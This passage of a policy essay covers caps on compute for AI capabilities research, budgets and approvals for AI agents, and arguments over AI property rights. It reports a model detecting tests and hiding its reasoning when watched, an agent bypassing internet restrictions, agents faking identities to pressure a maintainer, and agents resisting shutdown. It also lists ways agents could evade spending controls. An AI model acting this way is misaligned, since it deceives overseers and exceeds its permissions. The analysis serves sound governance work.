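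The company would then convert the hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents. The conversion ratio affects the reported share. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s serving customers and 40,000 newer chips doing research. If each newer chip is worth 2.5 H100s, research takes 50% of the compute. If the company rates them at 2, the reported share falls to 44% without any change in the work. Dean and Larsen would make companies publish their conversion ratios.

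AI systems and people would then classify the jobs together. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it makes AI more capable at all, even if it also makes AI safer. Capabilities work includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training stronger models, and running existing models to help with any of these. Chips that are switched off, broken or waiting as spares go into a separate idle category.

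The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of a random sample of the projects it classified as something other than capabilities work. Larger projects would be more likely to be sampled. If a tenth of the compute classified this way were really used for capabilities research, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one such project. If a fiftieth were, the chance would be 45%. Readers would still have to recognise the project from the company's own description.

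Finally, an outside auditor would check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it where false statements can be punished. They would start with the safety framework that companies publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and move to financial reports or a dedicated regulation as soon as possible. They expect chief executives and boards to check the figure more carefully themselves if they could be punished for a false one.

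### From 66% to 20%

Dean and Larsen illustrate the cap with two sets of invented figures for the same company.

| Use of compute | Without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, where the company trains on the results | 2% | about 1% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
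| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The share of compute used to improve capabilities, including customer requests that feed back into training, falls from 66% to 20%. The other active uses each grow about 2.7-fold, so safety research gains only seven of the 46 percentage points that the cap frees. A cap alone does not require any increase in safety research, so a company could use all the freed compute to serve customers.

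No company has published accounts like these, but Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing gives similar information in dollars. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that went to serving paying customers, and the outlet estimates that at least 66% went to training, research and internal use. A year earlier, the figures were 44% and about 52%.

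Anthropic's figure matches the 66% in the invented example partly by luck. It includes safety research and staff use of Claude for ordinary work, and a dollar may buy more computation on one chip than on another. Still, the example is realistic for at least one leading company, and Anthropic's research share has been rising.

The filing also suggests that customers would use the freed chips. Anthropic reported that customers wanted more compute than it could supply, and its revenue was almost seven times what it spent on serving them. Prices would probably fall if every company suddenly offered far more compute, but a cap could still bring in money at first, which a pause in building data centres would not do. The larger cost to a company would come later, when it had weaker models to sell than it would have had without the cap.

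### A delay of about a year

In the version of the proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think that delay is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the time to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or an international agreement proposed by MIRI.

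The delay is limited partly because a cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research allows more research compute as the company grows. If a company doubles its total compute every year, cutting that share from 66% to 15% puts its research compute a little over two years behind where it would have been, and it stays that far behind. After those two years, the company uses as much compute for research as it did before the cap, because its total stock of chips is much larger. A cap on the amount of research compute, rather than its share, would not loosen in this way.

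The C^a model gives a rough check on the estimate. With an exponent of 0.70, the cap cuts research to about 35% of its normal speed. Assuming total compute doubles every year, the delay is one year if the explosion would otherwise have come about ten months after the cap began, and 1.8 years if it would have come after three years. The calculation leaves out AI systems' growing contribution to research, so it can show only that a delay of about a year is plausible.

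In August, Lifland and colleagues modelled a similar policy that would limit companies to spending 5% of their compute on capabilities research. They assumed that the policy began once AI could fully automate software engineering, and that safety research would accidentally help capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on capabilities research would. Any estimate of the delay requires assumptions about when the cap begins and how much capabilities research happens despite it.

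### Ways around the accounts

Safety and capabilities research often overlap. A method that stops a model from ignoring instructions makes it both safer and more useful. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, that work counts against the capabilities allowance, so safety researchers would have to compete for it with people building the next model.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let real capabilities research escape the cap. The safest definition would count everything an AI company does as capabilities research, but then a company could not use its remaining compute for safety, and outsiders would have less access to its models. If their narrower definition proves too hard to apply, they suggest dropping the exemptions for safety work or product development.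 That would make the cap harder to evade but remove much of its advantage over a general ceiling.

Compute that doesn't appear in a company's accounts may be a bigger problem. If a company declares a million H100-equivalents, a 15% cap allows it to use 150,000 for capabilities research. If it secretly rents another 50,000, it can do research on a third more chips, although the hidden chips equal only 5% of its declared total. It might also pay another firm to generate training data, or use a competitor's model for its research. Chip sales records and electricity use could help an auditor find large undeclared sites, but a rental contract or a purchase of data leaves much less evidence.

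*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost every other method of pacing has the same problem. If a rule forbids the use of new models for AI research, for example, a company could still run them on chips that nobody monitors. An auditor would therefore need to know about all the company's compute, even if the rule didn't mention compute. This is a good reason to develop compute accounts before governments agree on a limit.

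Dean and Larsen say their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. With further measures, they hope to keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company reporting 15% under a 15% cap could be using 21%, which is 40% more than allowed. Under a 5% cap, it could be using 11%, more than double the limit. A regulator could set the cap lower to allow for this error, but that would mostly burden honest companies.

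A percentage cap also treats companies unevenly. Under a 15% cap, a company with a million chips could use 150,000 for capabilities research, while a research laboratory with 100,000 chips and no customers could use only 15,000 and would have to find other uses for the rest. Large companies could raise their allowance by expanding their customer business, even at a loss. Regulators could exempt smaller laboratories, but large companies might then pay those laboratories to do research for them.

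New technical tools may eventually help with parts of the audit. FlashProve, an Anthropic prototype, produces a mathematical proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it needs about 72 times as much chip time as normal use, so proving one reply in a thousand would add about 7% to the chip time spent serving customers. An auditor could use such spot checks to confirm that customers were getting the declared model, but the checks would not show what the company's other chips were doing.

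For now, auditors would rely mainly on records and access to staff. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. They can see some of the company's code, training data and monitoring systems, and one of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. The blogger thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The first assessments cover alignment (whether models pursue the goals their developers intended) and safeguards rather than compute. To audit compute, the assessors would need a full list of OpenAI's chips and rental contracts.

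### Four options for the United States

Lifland and colleagues set out four policies that the American government could use to control how quickly the country's companies make AI more capable. They suggest starting with the simplest and moving to the others as regulators become better prepared.

The simplest limit is a temporary pause on improving the most advanced models, including those that companies use only internally. A government could enforce it by requiring companies to either serve customers with their compute or leave it idle. Companies could no longer train frontier models, but their staff could still find more efficient ways to run existing ones. Companies that saw the pause coming might also generate training data beforehand to use when it ended.

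The second policy sets minimum shares of compute for work other than capabilities research, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research. Companies would keep the remaining 5% for capabilities research. They would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy data that AI systems had generated elsewhere. Otherwise, the compute reserved for customers could also help build the next model.

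Requiring companies to publish the research is meant to avoid the argument over what counts as safety research. A company that secretly used its safety share to improve capabilities would pay for the compute and then have to give the results to its competitors. But if researchers have to publish their code, companies may not let them work on the latest models, which would make the research less useful. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start with a minimum safety share of about 5%, allow auditors to approve some secrecy, and raise the share once the system seemed to work.

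The third policy, an alternative to the minimum shares, would let companies use an AI model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. The newest models would usually reach the public before they helped to design their successors. The rule has little effect when progress is slow, because a nine-month-old model is then nearly as good as a new one, but it becomes much stricter when progress is fast. People who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming might accept the rule because they would expect it to have little effect. The auditor would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

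Lifland and colleagues think the best policy in principle would limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming month leads to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and the government would set a maximum. As an example, they suggest about 1% a month for each of three companies, which gives a total risk of about 40% over 17 months (1 − 0.99⁵¹). They chose this limit because, in their example, a full-speed race carries a 75% risk, and 40% is about the lowest the United States could reach while staying ahead of China. They admit that this limit is enormously high by aviation standards.

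Unlike a compute cap, a risk limit would reward a company for using a safer but less efficient method. It would also allow faster progress when the evidence for safety was good. Lifland and colleagues think a constant cap adds most of its extra time early, when models are still fairly weak, and they would prefer more time near the end. But nobody has a reliable way to estimate these risks to within a percentage point. Companies would press assessors for lower estimates, and a hostile government could favour assessors who gave its opponents higher ones. A compute share is cruder but harder to dispute, so it is the better basis for a binding rule until assessors can show that their estimates are accurate.

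Lifland and colleagues believe the government could require pacing today with little preparation. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that no American law explicitly mentions compute allocation or training runs, so an agency would have to interpret an existing law broadly or wait for Congress to pass a new one. Getting legal authority for the policies could take much longer than writing the rules, even if the policies might be simple to carry out.

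### The Institute for Progress's conditions

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, supports a similar shift of compute, but only once specific dangers appear. Under its plan, a government would decide which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, IFP would encourage it to move resources towards spreading the benefits of existing AI or making further automation safer.

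In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues see real evidence of progress towards fully automated AI research, but think it is less clear how much such automation would speed up AI or whether it would be dangerous. They are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm, especially if governments carried it out badly. But they worry that without preparation, a political backlash could lead to worse policies, such as broad bans on new data centres.

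They set five conditions for any intervention:

- It targets only the development work that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
- It costs little, or has clear benefits, even if automated AI research turns out not to be dangerous.
- It does not put more cautious laboratories or countries at a disadvantage.
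- It does not create a regulatory system that somebody is likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.

A 15% cap from January 2027 does well on the second condition because it gives customers more compute, but it fails the first because it covers all capabilities research, dangerous or not. It would also be expensive if the danger never came. The disclosures alone fit the conditions much better, and Fist and colleagues recommend more transparency about automated AI research and faster work on verification. People who disagree about the cap could therefore still support building the accounts. If regulators wait for a threshold, they may recognise it late, particularly if AI research is already speeding up when they begin to measure it.

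### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

Both companies have slowed parts of their work this year. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in the summer after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. OpenAI used the pause to tighten security and run more safety tests. The run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

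Rodriguez reports that Astra could detect that it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Researchers had time during the pause to look for problems, but they could not block the release.

In September, OpenAI paused more of its work after an agent got around a restriction on internet access (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The pause covered other training of its most capable models, as well as tests and other uses in which they could operate tools. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, so the decision to restart was left to the company.

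Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company wants to protect its models' weights better and improve alignment. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and plans to move more than 100 others. It may postpone the run again if it is not satisfied in January.

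Smaller research projects have continued in the meantime. They could produce better methods for the delayed model, which may make up for part of the lost time once training starts. Lifland calls such a stock of unused methods a software overhang, which is one reason he wants to slow research as well as training runs. Anthropic also released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in November, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026).

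Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after a new frontier model finishes training, staff may use it for safety and security research but not to improve the next generation's capabilities. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, with a regulator able to extend the period. The table compares these periods with the nine-month rule, showing the newest permitted model's capability as a share of a newly trained model's if capability doubles every four months or every year.

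| Waiting period | Doubling every four months | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 92% | 97% |
| 60 to 90 days | 60 to 71% | 84 to 89% |
| Nine months | 21% | 59% |

The 14-day wait would barely slow research at either rate, though it would give people time to examine a new model before it helps build another. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would matter more, but mainly if progress is already very fast.

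Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads Anthropic's stock market filing to mean that the company will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will pace its work only if the whole industry does. The delay announced in November goes somewhat further, but Anthropic chose it and can end it. Under Amodei's proposed law, public authorities could block a company from training or using a model that failed to meet safety standards, so the company would no longer decide whether to restart.

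## Limits on what a single AI system may spend, own and do without approval

Even if a public authority decides how fast a company may train new models, the company still has to control how each of its AI systems uses the resources that system already has. Limiting a system's hardware is not enough if the system can also earn and spend money. If a company confines an AI agent to 64 chips but gives it a payment card with $10,000 on it, the agent could rent another 64 similar chips from a cloud company, at $2.50 an hour each, for just over two and a half days. It could also hire people online to do things that software can't, such as showing a passport or signing a lease.

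*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) points out that today's agents depend on compute and tools that a human operator provides. The operator can therefore stop an agent by no longer paying for it. An agent that earned money and reliably turned it into compute would no longer depend on any one user. It would grow only if it earned more than its compute cost. If it made a profit of 10% a week and spent all of it on more compute, $10,000 would grow to $1 million in about 48 weeks. If it lost 10% a week, half the money would be gone in about seven weeks. No real business would grow that steadily. A spending limit still has to cover what an agent earns as well as what its owner gives it.

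### Why an AI system might acquire more than its task needs

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the best-known reason to expect AI systems to gather resources. In *The Basic AI Drives*, posted in 2007 and published in 2008, he argued that a system with a harmless goal may still behave harmfully. A capable system chooses the actions that best serve its goal, and almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so the system has a reason to acquire them unless something else in its goals counts against it.

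Omohundro's example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is a robot rewarded only for winning chess games. More computing power would improve its play, and it could use money to buy chess books and tutors. Since its goal doesn't include obeying the law, it would have reason to break into computers and rob banks. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro said that an intelligent system would treat a barrier as a problem to solve, perhaps by building another system to do what it could not do itself. An agent with a spending limit might similarly get around it by acting through a second agent or a paid contractor.

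In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects to this argument because agents don't always do what would help them achieve their goals. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He says that predicting a catastrophe requires showing that many AI systems would value power so highly, and everything else so little, that they would permanently disempower humanity, and he thinks the usual arguments do not show this. Many of their examples involve simple systems with crude goals, whereas language models can weigh competing values. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it said no and explained why.

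A model's answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what it would do with a payment card and a difficult task. However, Thorstad's distinction is a good reply to anyone who treats an AI takeover as a logical consequence of having goals. The case for a spending limit assumes only that an agent may sometimes use more than its owner intended because doing so helps with its task. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in Omohundro's idea but doubts that it predicts much unless one knows the agent's goals. He thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which is a reason to keep any one system's resources far below that level.

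*AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes one of several incidents this year in which AI agents exceeded their permissions. In this incident, agents created fake online identities to press a software project's maintainer into accepting malicious code.

### Tests of the skills needed for self-replication

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests whether AI systems could copy themselves across the internet. To do so, a system would need to obtain its own weights, get money or compute, install itself on new machines and keep its access to them. AISI's *RepliBench* tests these steps separately, with 20 evaluations containing 65 tasks. AISI ran them in a closed environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

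AISI first tested seven models. With ten attempts at each task, the best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations and on the hardest versions of nine. Models were good at using a cloud company's website, renting a suitable machine and making cryptocurrency payments. Every model failed the identity check, which required a photograph of a face and a matching fake identity card. Some tried to draw the card from scratch. AISI expected better image generators to improve these results substantially.

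AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the evaluations, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. They did best at obtaining money and compute, and worse at installing copies and keeping them running. AISI considered them unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete many steps in a row undetected. Models have improved considerably since then, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

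*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes the evidence on self-replication as speculative and conflicting. It compares two studies from 2025. One gives weak evidence that models could replicate, and the other gives weak evidence against it. Neither showed a system getting resources, avoiding detection and continuing to expand without human help.

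The results are more worrying for spending than for self-replication. An agent can misuse money without copying itself, and the tested models could already buy compute well. Payments and cloud rentals are therefore sensible things to limit, because people can restrict them before agents have the harder skills that self-replication requires.

### Budgets, cards and identity checks

A company should limit an agent's compute, money and running time for each task, because any one of these limits alone would leave a gap. A time limit would not stop an agent from renting a thousand chips for an hour, a money limit would not cover chips the company already owns, and a compute limit would not stop the agent from hiring people. The company also has to enforce the limits outside the model, in the software that allocates chips and in the payment system, because a model might not follow an instruction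 to spend no more than $10,000.

Ramp's *Virtual cards for AI agents* (2026) describes how the payment part works. Ramp sells such cards, so it has an interest in presenting them favourably, but the steps are straightforward:

1. The agent asks the card issuer for a card number, stating a spending limit, the permitted types of seller and an expiry date.
2. The issuer compares the request with the company's policy and, if it complies, creates the card.
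3. When the agent tries to pay, software checks the amount, the type of seller, the region and how many payments the agent has made recently. It declines the payment if any check fails.
4. The company can cancel the card at once without affecting its other cards.

Since the agent requests its own cards, the company's policy must limit the agent's total spending across all of them. Otherwise an agent with a $1,000 limit per card could request ten cards and spend $10,000.

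An agent can stay within its spending limit and still buy things it wasn't authorized to buy, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026). For example, a company might give an agent $500 for file storage, and the agent might spend it on AI chips. A check on the type of seller would not catch this if the same cloud company sells both. Some cards cover a single transaction, while others provide a recurring budget. A single-transaction card lets the company decide on each purchase, provided that a person rather than software approves the card.

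PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources* (2026) questions why an agent should hold money at all, and proposes giving agents permission to draw on a company's funds instead. This also limits an agent's resources better, because the company keeps the money and can withdraw permission. Any income from the agent's work should also go into the company's account, without increasing the agent's budget.

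Payment networks are starting to include AI agents in their rules. Mastercard's Agent Pay programme requires agents to register and pass verification before they can make payments on their users' behalf, according to the company's 2025 announcement on Business Wire. Mastercard says its newer service for automated payments gives every agent a credential and lets organisations set spending limits that software enforces. The service covers cards and stablecoins, which are digital tokens usually tied to the value of a currency. Visa released a framework in April for purchases that software makes according to preset criteria (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*).

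These are mainly commercial rules for making payments trustworthy, and a verified agent may still have a very large budget. Card networks have a commercial reason to write them. According to PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026), the most valuable position in business payments is shifting towards those who decide what the software may do. According to Sataua's *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (2026), many shoppers want to approve purchases themselves. That could help to keep people involved until they find approval a nuisance.

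The law mostly deals with the person or company behind an account. American banks must identify their customers, so an AI system cannot simply open an account in its own name. Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract for the person using it even if nobody reviewed the deal. Cloud companies face less consistent identity requirements. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities.

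Cryptocurrency is a larger gap. Anyone can create a wallet, the equivalent of an account, without showing identification, and the models in AISI's tests could already handle cryptocurrency payments. An agent that found a cloud company willing to accept cryptocurrency from an anonymous customer could avoid both the bank's check and the cloud company's. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose identity checks for large cloud customers, which would help to close this gap however the customer paid.

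Each of an agent's accounts and rentals should also have a named person or company that can stop the agent and must pay for any harm it causes. This gives a bank or cloud company someone to contact when it notices a problem. The requirement works less well if the name belongs to a shell company with no assets, or to someone the agent has paid to pass an identity check. Cloud companies could ask who controls a business customer and refuse to rent large amounts of compute to any business that cannot answer.

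### Which states bar AI from personhood or ownership

An AI system cannot legally own its budget in the United States because the law treats it as property rather than a person. Some states have passed laws to preserve this status. The table combines accounts from The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and an article by Fox News.

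| State | Stage | What the law or bill does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Rules out legal personhood for AI |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | Rules out legal personhood for AI |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Forbids courts and public bodies to recognise AI, land, plants or bodies of water as legal persons |
| Tennessee | Law according to the forum post, pending according to The Regulatory Review in June 2026 | Restricts the legal status of AI |
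| Oklahoma | Passed the House by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026 | Restricts the legal status of AI |
| Ohio | Bill | Declares AI nonsentient and bars it from legal personhood |
| Missouri | Bill | Declares AI nonsentient and bars it from legal status, property ownership and corporate roles |

South Carolina and Washington also had bills pending in June, and twelve states have had such bills since 2022, according to the forum post. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* is typical in combining a claim about consciousness with a rule about legal status. One objection in the forum post is that lawmakers cannot settle whether AI is conscious. A state could forbid AI to own property without settling that question, because the reasons for limiting an agent's resources do not depend on whether it is conscious.

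Laws that bar AI systems from owning property would do little to limit what those systems control. A person could set up a company, put $1 million in its account and approve whatever an AI system recommended. The company would own the money, but the AI system would in effect decide how to spend it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that some AI systems may effectively own themselves. A law against AI ownership therefore also needs a rule about who decides how the money is spent.

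### Paying a budget in instalments

A company can keep that decision with people by releasing an agent's budget in parts. Suppose an agent has 30 days to research new battery materials. It can use 32 chips throughout, or 23,040 chip-hours, and spend $40,000 on data, laboratory services and contractors. At $2.50 per chip-hour the whole project costs $97,600. The company releases a tenth at a time:

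| Resource | Whole project | One instalment |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 30 days | 3 days |
| Compute | 23,040 chip-hours | 2,304 chip-hours |
| Money for purchases | $40,000 | $4,000 |
| Total cost | $97,600 | $9,760 |

The agent stops when any one of its three allowances runs out. If it found a way to use 320 chips instead of 32, it would reach the compute limit after about seven hours. To continue, it submits its results, an account of what it spent and a plan for the next instalment. A named employee checks the account against the card issuer's and cloud company's records, then approves the plan, changes it or ends the project.

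Nine of these decision points follow the initial release. Like the expiring permissions for chips, the budget runs out unless somebody renews it. The agent can spend at most $9,760 without a new approval, provided it has no hidden income and cannot buy on credit. The company should also save its work and cancel unused cards at the end of each instalment, so that stopping the project does not destroy useful results or leave money available.

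If the agent waits four hours for approval at each decision point, the project takes 36 hours, or 5%, longer. If it waits twelve hours, the delay is 15%. The agent could reduce the delay by submitting each request half a day before its instalment ends and working while somebody reads it. The company could also start with small instalments and increase them as the agent's record improves, although good behaviour with $1,000 may not predict what an agent would do with $1 million.

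A spending limit on one agent also has to account for other agents. A hundred agents with $4,000 each have $400,000 between them, and they might pool it or divide a forbidden project into parts that each look harmless. The company should therefore set a combined limit for agents that share a project and let one reviewer see all their requests.

### When approval becomes routine

Suppose the company has 100 such agents, which together make 900 requests in 30 days, or 30 a day. If a careful review takes 45 minutes, the company needs about three people reviewing full-time every day. With 1,000 agents making 300 requests a day, it needs about 28. A single reviewer would have just over a minute and a half for each of those 300 requests.

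Even a reviewer with enough time may stop paying attention. If one request in 200 is a problem, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 99.5% of the time, so his record looks excellent until a bad request causes serious harm.

Requiring human approval does not ensure careful review. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies of hospital software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions, and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. Many overrides were reasonable because the warnings often did not matter for the patient, but people who routinely dismiss warnings are more likely to miss an important one. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. It concluded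 that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask, and that the policies can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable.

Neither study covers budget requests from AI agents. A reviewer with 45 minutes and a list of payments may do better than a doctor with a full waiting room. But an AI agent writes its own request and may be good at making it persuasive. Kulveit and colleagues expect the problem to get worse because AI labour may become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee. They also expect companies that insist on strict human review to be at a competitive disadvantage.

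Smaller instalments reduce the possible loss from each mistake but increase the number of requests:

| Number of instalments | Cost of one instalment | Requests from 100 agents | Hours of review at 45 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $19,520 | 400 | 300 |
| 10 | $9,760 | 900 | 675 |
| 30 | $3,253 | 2,900 | 2,175 |

More reviews help only if reviewers keep reading the requests carefully. Suppose a misuse of funds is visible in three successive requests. A careful reviewer with a 50% chance of noticing it each time has about an 88% chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.5³). A tired reviewer with a 5% chance each time has about a 14% chance. Both figures assume that the chances are independent, which is optimistic if the same person has already accepted the misuse once.

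A company could let software approve small, ordinary purchases and have people review requests to rent many more chips, pay a new contractor or give another agent money. It could also insert fake requests that should be rejected and measure how many the reviewers catch, much as airports test baggage screeners with fake images of weapons. If reviewers miss too many, the company should run fewer agents. Otherwise it could keep adding agents for as long as it can afford the chips, leaving reviewers less time for each request.

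Using AI to review approval requests would save time, but a model similar to the agent might miss the same things, and somebody would also have to check the AI reviewer. The reviewer would be most useful for finding discrepancies between an agent's report and its payment records, which a person can then verify.

### Kulveit and colleagues' case for restricting AI ownership

Kulveit and colleagues worry that people could lose control of society even if every AI agent obeyed its instructions. People have influence now because economies and governments need them. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Workers can strike, customers can shop elsewhere, and governments need citizens' taxes and cooperation. If AI systems did most of the work, people would lose much of this influence. A government that got its revenue from AI companies'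 profits would have less reason to care what its citizens thought.

People could remain formally in charge without having much real control. Politicians might still vote on laws but rely on AI systems to draft them, explain them and predict their effects. Oversight boards might still exist but depend on other AI systems to understand what they oversee. The reviewer who approves hundreds of requests a day is a small example of the same problem.

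Among other measures, Kulveit and colleagues consider restricting AI ownership of assets and participation in markets, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxing revenue from AI more heavily. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a limit costs companies, the more reason they have to evade it, and countries without limits may become richer and more powerful. They also want to measure how much AI systems spend without supervision. Records of who approved each instalment would provide some of that information if they also included how long each review took.

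A good reply to their argument is that people may intervene before they lose their influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for sharing the assumption that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. That assumption looks doubtful given this year's politics. Voters have restricted data centres in local ballots while they still have jobs and elections. If AI began to replace workers on a large scale, resistance would probably be stronger.

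This reply gives a reason to expect some intervention, but not necessarily an effective one. Voters may find it easier to oppose a building in their town than to notice that officials have come to depend on AI advice. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that AI could strengthen a government's surveillance and security forces, which might make resistance much harder if people waited too long. A limit on what AI systems may control would be more useful if it came before governments and companies relied on them.

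### Salib and Goldstein's case for property and contract rights

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, reach almost the opposite conclusion about ownership. They consider future AI systems that are at least as capable as people, make long-term plans and have goals that differ from ours. The company that owns such a system would have good reason to switch it off or reprogram it, since a replacement might serve the company better. Expecting this, the system would have reason to resist. As each side grew more afraid of the other, it would have more reason to strike first.

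They describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, even though both would be better off with peace. Invented numbers show how it works, and how trade might change it:

| | Both keep the peace | One attacks and the other does not | Both attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without trade | 3 each | 4 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 1 each |
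| With valuable trade | 10 each | 4 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 1 each |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whether its opponent stays peaceful (a payoff of 4 instead of 3) or attacks (1 instead of 0). If trade is valuable, a side that expects peace does better by keeping it, because an attack would end the future gains from trade.

Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm. For example, people might offer an AI system computing power for its own goals in exchange for a cancer treatment. Without contract rights, the system could not rely on receiving the computing power, and without property rights it could not keep it. Corporations already have these rights. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be switched off would be less useful, since people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became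 more powerful. Threatening further punishment would achieve little if a system already expected to be switched off. They accept that private rights would not prevent every conflict, but see them as a foundation for imposing legal duties on AI systems.

Their argument shows that strict limits have a drawback, because a system that can never gain by cooperating has less reason to cooperate. But trade would protect people only while they had something valuable to offer. If the benefit of peace in the table fell from 10 to 3, attacking would again be the better choice. Even at 10, a side that expected an attack would do better to attack first, so the two sides would still need to trust each other.

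Salib and Goldstein answer the first point with comparative advantage. Suppose an AI system could earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs or $50 an hour writing letters, while a person could earn only $20 an hour writing letters. If chips were scarce, the AI system would do better to design drugs and leave the letters to people. But if its owner could rent another chip for $2 an hour to write the letters, a person would have to work for 80 cents an hour to compete. Trade would still be possible, but the person might not earn enough to live on. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems might also outbid people for land and energy.

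Letting an AI system own property would also weaken approval by instalments, because a system with $1 million of its own could rent chips without approval and use the profits to rent more. A compromise would let a system earn a small, capped amount that it could spend only on approved uses. This would give it something to lose, though perhaps not enough to make peace more attractive than an attack.

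Salib and Goldstein's argument becomes relevant if AI systems have lasting goals of their own and enough power to threaten people, so it does not count against an expense limit for an agent that buys cloud storage today. Giving AI systems property rights before they reach that point would remove a useful control in return for an uncertain benefit. It would also be hard to reverse, because taking the property back could provoke the conflict that the rights were meant to prevent.

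## Rival states, treaties and what happens when a limit ends

Rival governments face a dilemma much like the one between people and a powerful AI system. Each government might be safer if both slowed down, but neither wants to slow down alone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

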